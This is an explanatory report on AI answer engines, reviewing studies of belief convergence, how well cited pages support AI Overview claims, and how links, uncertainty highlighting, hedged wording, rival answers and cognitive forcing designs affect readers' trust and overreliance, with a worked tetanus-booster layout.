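The result also depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If it adds up 100 people's beliefs as separate pieces of evidence, confidence can grow quickly. If it averages them, each person's belief gets a weight of 1/100, and the loop crosses the threshold only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust usually falls as groups grow, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge pull the system back towards the truth.

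They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people who consulted an expert on topics such as population decline. The expert, played by the same model, took its views from the group. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the models may not behave as people would, and they had no outside evidence to consult.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They first removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, mostly from apps that used the site as a free service. They then extracted the concepts in the messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts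 related to morality, politics or religion.

If the loop exists, the variety of users' concepts should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, each time OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

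WildChat records what people typed, which doesn't directly show what they believed. People may bring different tasks to a new version of the model, and someone who asks a narrower range of questions hasn't necessarily narrowed their opinions. Qiu and colleagues also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trained on these conversations. They describe the evidence as early, and it is too weak to show that real users are locking in false beliefs. The site also isn't a search engine. With an answer engine that retrieves pages, the loop could run through articles that people write from AI answers, even if the company never trains on users' queries.

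### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to use either an answer engine or a ranked list of results and then compared how much beliefs varied within each group. The claim that answer engines make people think more alike than ranked lists do is therefore untested.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because it measured the spread of beliefs before and after people talked to language models about public questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, individuals moved by about 0.9 points in one set of questions and 1.3 in the other. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 and 0.10, so people ended up slightly further apart. It had fallen by about 0.13 in the deliberative polls that supplied the questions, where citizens discussed the issues with one another. But the study did not compare the conversations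 with ranked search, and a conversation adapts to the user more than a fixed summary does.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) presents a method for studying opinions when people also influence one another. The researchers arranged 25 participants in a grid and asked whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants read their neighbours' statements, without knowing which came from AI, and revised their own. A researcher could give one such group an answer engine and another a ranked list of sources, then compare how much more alike each group's opinions became.

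A simpler test, without a network, would compare how much beliefs vary among people who read the same answer and among people who read none. If the answer shrinks the standard deviation of beliefs by 15%, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it, provided the beliefs are roughly normally distributed. Detecting a 5% reduction would take about 3,000 per group. Xu, Dash and colleagues already have data on nearly 400 people who saw no summary and about 800 who saw each kind of summary. Their hypotheses were about average attitudes, but the same data could show whether people who read the same summary also ended up with more similar attitudes.

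## How to cite sources so that readers can check

People who read the same AI answer can still judge it independently if its links let them check its claims. This works only if the linked pages contain the claims and readers see the relevant passage. Audits of AI answers show how often the pages support the claims, and experiments show how readers use the links.

### How often the cited pages back the claims

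*Citation support* means that the cited page backs the sentence beside the citation. Xu and colleagues came close to measuring it for the AI Overviews that their trending queries brought up in spring 2026. They downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per overview. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page that its overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

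| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | 84.6% |
| Vague | The claim in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting statements about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing on the point | 7.0% |

The claims with the last three labels make up 11.0% of the total. One such claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to a cited page it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another was that Coachella tickets were available from AXS, a seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. While 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, in about 3% the unsupported claims outnumbered the rest.

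Two people checked the model's work and agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they reviewed. In another sample, only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model had extracted were faulty, but it had missed 273 others. The audit therefore covers about five-sixths of the facts in the overviews.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be about half the reported rate. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the cited links. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

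But a reader who clicks a link may fail to find support more often than one time in nine. The audit passed a claim if any of the cited pages supported it, and a typical overview cites eight. Someone who opens only the link beside a sentence will miss support on the other seven.

A page can also support a false claim. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of the several sources cited in the overview said Paul had won, and it was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A check that required only a supporting page would have passed this claim.

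A cited site's good reputation is also weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results, where half the links went to social media and similar sites. The top-ranked link scored slightly higher than the overview's sources for the same query (0.78 versus 0.74). But the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the overview's claims.

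### What has changed since 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations in early answer engines. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the statement beside them. Citations fully supported 58.7% of statements from Bing Chat and 67.6% from a rival, NeevaAI.

By comparison, 89% of the claims in the 2026 audit had support. Answer engines have probably improved, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The 2026 audit covered only Google, counted vague support and accepted support from any cited page, while in the earlier one a statement's own citations had to fully support it. AI Overviews do now include links more consistently. Every one that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, whereas Aral and colleagues found many without references a year earlier.

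The links can still change from one search to the next. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time, with the same device type and location. On average, 66% of the sources that appeared in either run of AI Overviews appeared in both, compared with 78% for ranked results. For two lists of ten, that means about eight shared sources in the overviews and nearly nine in the ranked results.

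Small changes in wording had a larger effect than repeating an identical query. The researchers edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by turning "what is" into "what's". On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the overlap for AI Overviews was 0.49 after these edits, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an identical query. For ranked results, it was 0.74, compared with 0.86. When an overview's sources changed more, its text usually did too.

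These figures measure which sources recur, not whether those sources support the claims, and a different list of sources may be just as good. But a woman who wants to show her doctor the page behind an answer may not find it again. A company also can't assume that because one answer passed a check, the next version will too.

### Where the model got the claim

A link can support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. Suppose a model learned the ten-year tetanus interval in training, writes it from memory, and then attaches a health agency's page that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such a citation correct but not *faithful*, because the model didn't rely on the page. They found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful, and call the practice post-rationalisation.

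A reader who only wants to check the interval can use the link whether the model worked from the page or from memory. But if the agency revises its advice, a model that works from the page will pick up the new interval, while one that works from memory may repeat the old one and look for a page that still gives it.

A system that writes its answer first and then looks for a matching page is making a confirmatory query, so the reader may never see pages that disagree. The web is so large that the system can find a match for many false claims as well as true ones. In Goldman's terms, agreement from a page chosen this way adds little evidence.

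### How links affect trust

Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults Google's written answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. One group saw the text labelled as AI, and another saw the same text laid out as a traditional search result. A third group of 785 people saw the AI version with its links, which Li and Aral had removed for the other two groups. People rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

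People trusted the AI-labelled text 0.043 points less than the same text without the label, and were 0.141 points less willing to share it with a friend. The difference in trust is doubtful, because when the researchers reshuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, they got a difference at least that large in 27% of the shuffles. The difference in willingness to share held up under the same test.

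Links raised trust in the AI text by 0.091 points and willingness to share it by 0.121, and both results held up. The increase in trust was small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral changed one link in some of the answers so that it didn't open or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was only 0.021 points lower, which could easily be chance. The other links still worked, so even someone who clicked might have missed the bad one. The experiment shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but not how they would react if every link failed. It also measured trust in mostly accurate answers, not whether people came to believe something false.

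Two of Google's answers were already wrong without being altered. The one about fighting inflation recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. It was one of only three answers for which links clearly raised trust.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. The cited pages were relevant to the answer for some people and picked at random from earlier participants' questions for others. Hovering over a citation's number revealed a web address. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so going from one citation to five made no clear difference.

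Answers with random citations scored about 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones. People looked at the addresses for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations, so noticing that citations were random could explain the whole gap only if it lowered the score by nearly three points each time. The answers with random citations that people did check still averaged 7.55. Each person saw only one kind of citation, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the groups. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they estimate that answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

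People trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. This is a correlation, so people may check answers they already doubt, or they may lose trust because of what they find. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Trust in later answers didn't fall after people had looked at a random citation.

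### When sources help readers catch a mistake

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources reduce overreliance. Each of 308 US adults got eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered the questions, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

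| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Two of the differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Sources on their own cut overreliance by 10 points and also increased agreement with right answers. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong.

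Sources without an explanation produced the least overreliance. Compared with people who had only sources, people who had both sources and an explanation were 6.5 points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, providing both gives better overall accuracy unless more than about 43% of answers are wrong.

Some explanations included evidence that the answer was wrong. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, even though its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

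When Theta was wrong, sources didn't make people less confident in their final answers. Their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when Theta gave sources without an explanation, although only 32% of those answers were correct. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a source, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance.

Clicking often failed to correct the mistake. People opened at least one source for 25% of the wrong answers that had them, and still accepted 63% of those answers. They accepted 76% of the ones they didn't check. The formula for overreliance in terms of checking gives

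$$0.75 \times 0.758 + 0.25 \times 0.63 \approx 0.73$$

If everyone had clicked, and had succeeded as often as those who did, overreliance would have fallen from 73% to 63%. If the same quarter of answers had been checked but every check had worked, it would have fallen to 57%. These estimates are rough because people chose when to click. Making the evidence easier to find on the page may reduce overreliance more than getting more people to open the page.

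In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate nine AI answers for accuracy. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question, with extracts, and a third had to run a search themselves. About nine in ten of the results contained a correct answer.

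| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | Genuine | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer with search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Answer with own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The results nearly doubled the gap in ratings between genuine answers and those with minor errors, from 0.32 points to 0.62, without anyone having to click. People who ran their own search also rated genuine answers higher, and their gap was 0.74. But they felt more confident in their ratings of both genuine and wrong answers, so the extra confidence wasn't always justified. Even with help, people rated answers with minor errors above 3 out of 5.

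The results of these experiments are consistent if links reassure readers, whatever they lead to, but also let readers discover mistakes when they see what the sources say. In Li and Aral's experiment, the sources were unlikely to help because most of the answers were right and people had to click to find the one bad link. Kim and colleagues supplied pages that contradicted the wrong answers, and some people opened them, while Nahar and colleagues showed the contradiction on the screen.

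Both successful experiments used mostly accurate sources. When the linked pages repeat the error, as the satirical boxing post did, reading them could make people more likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues found something similar when people searched for false news stories.

Companies also have a reason to hesitate to help readers find mistakes, because doing so made the AI look worse in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Participants rated it 3.55 out of 5 when they saw no search results and about 3.3 when they saw some or searched for themselves.

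### A procedure, applied to one sentence

Designers have to prevent errors like the one in an answer that Li and Aral collected from Google in January 2024. The answer said that people aged 19 to 26 should have a booster of Tdap or Td, two vaccines that protect against tetanus, every ten years. The article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. A 50-year-old who read the answer could conclude that he didn't need one.

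The designer should first split the sentence into separate claims and attach each citation to one of them. This sentence claims that either vaccine will do, that the interval is ten years, and that the advice covers ages 19 to 26. If one link covers all three claims, a reader who opens the article and sees "every 10 years" will probably be satisfied. A separate citation for the age range draws the reader's attention to the part that is wrong. Software can split the sentences, but people should check samples of its work, because the software in Xu and colleagues' audit missed about one fact in six.

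Before it displays anything, the engine should then find the passage that is supposed to support each claim and compare the two. Suppose the article says, "All adults should have a Td or Tdap booster every 10 years." The vaccines and the interval pass the check, but the age range fails. Xu and colleagues' labels would work here if the engine tested each claim against its own citation instead of against every page in the answer. It should repeat the check whenever the text or the sources change. A second model may be a safer checker, because the model that wrote the answer could misread the passage the same way twice.

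When a citation fails, the engine should remove it and correct the claim. Removing only the link would leave the 50-year-old with the same bad advice, so the engine could rewrite the sentence to say that all adults should have the booster. If it finds no support for a claim, it should leave the claim out or show it without a link. Some readers will take the missing link as a warning, as 29 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they did.

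The engine should search for the question, "who needs a tetanus booster", rather than for another page that gives the ages as 19 to 26. Some website has probably copied the mistake, and a link to it would make the false claim look better supported. The engine also shouldn't quietly discard pages that contradict the claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources that helped people reject wrong answers were ones that a strict support check would have removed. If the engine can't resolve the conflict, it should show it to readers.

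Next, the engine should show the supporting passage beside the claim, along with the publisher's name and the date:

> Adults in the United States should have a Td or Tdap booster every ten years.
>
> *"All adults should have a Td or Tdap booster every 10 years."* National health agency, United States, updated March 2026.

The reader can now compare the two sentences without leaving the answer. A British reader can see from the publisher's name that the advice is American, and any reader can see from the date whether it might be out of date. A short extract can mislead if the next line contains an exception, perhaps for people who never had the first course of the vaccine, so the link should open the page at that passage. Many of Google's links already include the text of the passage so that a browser can find it.

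Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure on readers. The experiments by Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues show how links in an answer affect readers. The search results in Nahar and colleagues' experiment come closest to a visible passage, but they were extracts about the whole question rather than evidence for one claim. The Wikipedia passages that Si and colleagues put beside an AI explanation were longer and made the task much slower. None of these teams compared a bare link with a matching passage, varied whether readers saw a publisher's name and date, or compared one citation per claim with one per paragraph. Xu and colleagues tested the accuracy of automatic support checks, but not their effect on readers.

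A designer can fill some of these gaps by planting bad citations in a test before launch. These should include the faults that audits find most often: pages that discuss the subject but don't contain the claim, and pages that contradict it. Broken links are easier to spot and easier for software to remove. The test also needs true claims with good citations.

Suppose 75% of readers accept the false age range when it has no citation. A drop to 65% when a citation contradicts it would mean that readers are using the evidence, while a rise to 80% would mean that the link is only reassuring them. Detecting that drop would take about 330 people in each group if each person judged one false claim. The designer should test both bare links and visible passages.

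## How to show doubt and disagreement and prompt checking

A supporting passage beside each claim helps only the readers who look at it, and few people will check all thirteen claims in a typical AI Overview. Designers can point readers to the doubtful claims with colour, which takes readers the least effort, or with wording. They can also set out rival answers where authorities disagree, or make people think before they see an answer, which takes the most effort.

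### Colouring the doubtful parts

*Uncertainty highlighting* colours parts of an answer according to the model's confidence in them. Spatharioti and colleagues tested it in a second experiment on choosing SUVs, with 120 people and no ranked results. Everyone used a tool built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, because OpenAI provided the probability GPT-3 assigned to each word or number it wrote. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text.

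On the hard task, which again included the 4Runner, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Each group had about 40 people, so the five-point gap between the coloured versions could easily be chance, and the green may not have helped.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began the hard task by putting the whole comparison into one query, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups sent a meaningful follow-up, compared with at most 2 of 19 in the plain group. On the easy task just before, only 5 of 24 in the coloured groups had followed up, so people mostly made the extra effort where it was needed.

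Asking again helped because the researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. A real engine may repeat its mistake, so the experiment shows what coloured text can achieve when a second query works. People who saw coloured text rated the tool slightly lower for reliability and experience, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

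Li and Aral got a less encouraging result. In their experiment, 817 people saw Google's nine answers with highlighting but without links. Green meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Compared with plain AI text, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points out of 7 and willingness to share by 0.179. People also spent about five seconds less on each page.

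Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because every answer had either both colours or only orange, so nobody saw green alone. People trusted the orange-only answers 0.338 points less than the two-colour ones. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and the two-colour version hardly changed it.

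The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. A warning is supposed to lower trust in a doubtful claim. Highlighting lowered trust in Google's answers about inflation and vaccines, both of which contained mistakes. It also lowered trust in the answer about the harms of climate change. Nobody tested whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

The tasks also gave people different ways to respond. An SUV buyer who saw a red number knew which figure was in doubt, needed that figure to choose, and could query it again at once. Li and Aral's readers saw orange sentences in prose about subjects such as tax policy, with no links to open and no search box, so they could do little except trust the answer less. A designer who colours a claim should therefore put a way to check it beside it.

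Highlighting also helps only if the colours tend to fall on the wrong claims. Suppose an engine makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and colours 15. If 6 of the coloured claims are wrong, a coloured claim has a 40% chance of being wrong and an uncoloured one less than 5%. A reader who checks only the coloured claims can find 6 errors. If the colours fall at random, the reader will find one or two errors on average, and may feel reassured about the uncoloured claims.

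Spatharioti and colleagues warn that the probability a model gives its own words doesn't necessarily match their correctness, and that training models on human preferences can make the match worse. They cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which colours helped programmers more when they showed how likely a piece of code was to need editing than when they showed the model's probabilities. In an answer engine, a model that copies a false claim from a web page may give every word of it a high probability. Colours based on what other pages say, like those Li and Aral added by hand, would reveal that mistake unless the other pages had copied it too.

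### Saying "I'm not sure"

An engine can also express doubt in words, which need no colour key. Readers respond to wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

The effect was much smaller when people had full answers with links. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For some people, the researchers added a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", to the start of half the answers. Others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

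| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Wish to use the system, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's accuracy compared with no hedges. The gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance, as could the difference in accuracy between the two wordings. The only clear difference between the wordings was that people who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system. People without AI did best, but the system the others used was wrong half the time.

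Participants also interpreted the wordings differently. Those who saw "I'm not sure" more often attributed the doubt to the system's own limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw "It's unclear" more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting (51.5% against 41.3%). To describe the doubt accurately, a designer can use "I'm not sure" when the engine couldn't find or interpret the evidence, and "the evidence is unclear" when good sources conflict.

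The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge told people nothing about whether that answer was wrong. It made them more cautious all the same. With first-person hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Accuracy changed like this:

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
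| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 when the answer was wrong. On those figures, adding one improves accuracy only if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. Both thresholds are rough, but they show why an engine that is right 91% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer. Doing so would lower its readers' accuracy by about 2 points with first-person hedges and about 9 with impersonal ones. The engine should hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong, which again requires a reliable measure of its own confidence.

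Hedging some answers may also make readers more cautious about answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues tested only one session, so they couldn't show whether readers would start to ignore the phrase after seeing it many times.

### Showing rival answers

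Colours and hedges can warn readers that an answer may be wrong, but they don't show the alternatives. Readers often don't find these themselves, because they search for what they already suspect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. When people wrote search terms on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned towards one side, depending on the topic. The lean tended to match the person's existing belief, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

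When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. The wording still affected what people chose. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 346 students in the Netherlands to search Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

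ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect on beliefs, even though they mentioned the opposing view. A one-sided question about gas prices shifted beliefs about as much with ChatGPT as with Google. The shift with ChatGPT was much smaller for nuclear energy and larger for crime rates.

Asking readers to correct for this themselves didn't work well. Searching a second time didn't make people's final beliefs depend any less on their original ones. In another study, people considered beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds. This reduced the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks by only about half, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

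Changing the answer was more promising. In a study of 793 people, Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots that answered questions about age and mental ability in up to about 250 words. They told one to give the most relevant answer and the other to give a balanced answer with pros and cons. People who got the balanced answer took a more positive view of ageing (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer no less useful or relevant. A company could therefore broaden its answers without annoying its users, at least on this subject.

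A change in average opinion doesn't show that people moved closer to the truth, and Leung and Urminsky didn't score beliefs for accuracy. Another of their studies gives better evidence that broader results make people's final beliefs depend less on their initial ones. Of 751 people, some searched Google for caffeine in their own words and others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who began one point apart ended up about 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own words, and 0.55 if they used the broad term. Broader results therefore made beliefs slightly more alike, which would count as a loss if we looked only at belief diversity, but they also made each person's belief depend less on how they had happened to word a query.

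Broader results might also expose people to more inaccurate content, and Leung told Biz New Orleans (*Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*) that the team still needs to work out when this might happen. The paired explanations that Si and colleagues tested, for example, left people less accurate overall than a single explanation did.

An engine therefore needs to decide when to give more than one answer. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how models respond to opposing arguments, covers only questions whose two possible answers are a matter of opinion. On such questions, such as voter identification, an engine should set out the main positions. Where competent authorities disagree on a practical matter, as they do on tetanus boosters, it should also give more than one answer and say who recommends each. But it should plainly reject a false story, such as the one about the Ukrainian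 monastery, and mention it only to explain why it is false.

The engine should follow Goldman and count fifty websites that copied one claim as a single source. It should also show how much support each side has. Two columns of the same length suggest equal support, even if one represents every major health authority and the other a single retired doctor.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their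 own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, though people with no AI still did far better. Overall accuracy didn't improve, which implies that the forcing designs lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table puts accuracy on those meals at about 72% when people saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with a forcing design. On these figures, adding friction to every question raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an engine that is wrong 9% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly three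 percentage points.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users for their preference would therefore tend to pick the wrong one.

To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues split people by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both halves got much better at spotting the ingredient, but only those who enjoy thinking got clearly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while that of the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Those who enjoy thinking also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the others did not. Forcing designs could therefore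 widen the performance gap between readers and drive away the people they help most.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered each question before seeing the model's answer and then judged whether each cited text supported it, but the study still found false reliance.

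The kind of thinking a design prompts seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for pieces of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to people's mental load, but people thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that restricting access to a chatbot mainly changed when people thought it worth asking. One participant who faced a timer gave up on the chatbot and did the writing alone. To improve people's understanding, the study suggests putting friction at the point where they interpret an answer.

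Friction may best support variety of ideas when it comes before any answer appears. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who came up with ideas on their own before getting AI help had more original ideas than writers who had help from the start. People who look up a vaccine schedule have less to gain from this because they want the correct interval rather than original ideas.

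### Moving the answer down or behind a button

Search companies could add a little friction by putting the written answer below the links. In the raw milk experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, a summary in the middle of the page swayed attitudes less than one at the top. About 78% of people shown the summary at the top said they noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those shown it in the middle. Few readers therefore miss the answer when it is moved down, at least on a short page. In the browser trial by Agarwal and Sen, an overview lower on the page didn't reduce clicks, although Google had chosen its position.

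The company could also show the answer only when the reader clicks a button. Buçinca and colleagues tested such a button and found no significant difference between it and the other forcing designs, but their groups were too small to show that it works equally well. The browser trials didn't test a button.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested the order of evidence and answer more directly. It randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise judging ten health claims with an AI verdict first, with the evidence first, or with sources alone. In a test straight afterwards, the two AI groups judged four claims with the assistant and then four without it. Without it, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the verdict-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. These raw averages don't show that seeing the evidence first left people better able to judge alone.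 The claims without the assistant always came last, so tiredness may explain part of both falls.

The experiment can't show whether putting the evidence first helps people catch mistakes, because the assistant's verdicts were always correct. The groups also differed in whether people committed to a judgment and revised it, as well as in the order of evidence and answer.

### A layout for the tetanus question

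Suppose someone types "why do adults need a tetanus booster every ten years". The question assumes the American advice. A designer could answer it like this:

> If you have a deep or dirty wound, get medical advice today.
>
> Health authorities disagree about routine boosters for adults.
>
> United States: one every ten years. *(Passage from the agency's page, with its name and date)*
>
> United Kingdom: none for most people who have had five doses. *(Passage from the agency's page, with its name and date)*
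>
> I'm not sure how this applies if you had your doses in several countries. *(Coloured orange, with a button that searches for this point)*
>
> How many doses have you had? *(A choice of numbers, or "I don't know")*
>
> Show a summary for me. *(A button)*

The layout uses "disagree" for the dispute between authorities and "I'm not sure" for the gap in what the engine could find. Only the engine's doubt is orange, because colouring both recommendations would suggest that the engine might have misreported them. The line about wounds comes first and can be read without any extra steps, since someone who has stepped on a rusty nail shouldn't have to count his childhood vaccinations before he gets help.

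| Element | What it is for | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Line about wounds | Gets urgent cases to a doctor quickly | People given a story about a wound take longer to choose medical care than with a plain answer |
| Two recommendations | Shows that the advice depends on the country, whatever the query assumed | Readers can't say afterwards which country recommends what, or they come to doubt that the vaccine works at all |
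| Orange sentence with a search button | Sends readers to the weakest point | Trust in the whole answer falls but few people search, or those who search are no more often right |
| Question about doses | Gets readers to recall the fact on which their own answer depends | People pick a number at random, leave the page, or accept a wrong summary as often as they would without the question |
| Summary on request | Lets people see the evidence before the conclusion | Nearly everyone presses the button at once and remembers nothing from the passages |

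To test the question about doses, the designer could show some people a summary with a planted error, such as one telling a British woman with five doses that she is overdue for a sixth. Other people should get a correct summary, to check that the question doesn't make people reject everything. If 60% accept the false summary without the question, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 390 people in each group. The designer should remove one element at a time, because testing the whole layout against a plain answer wouldn't show which elements were worth the time they take.

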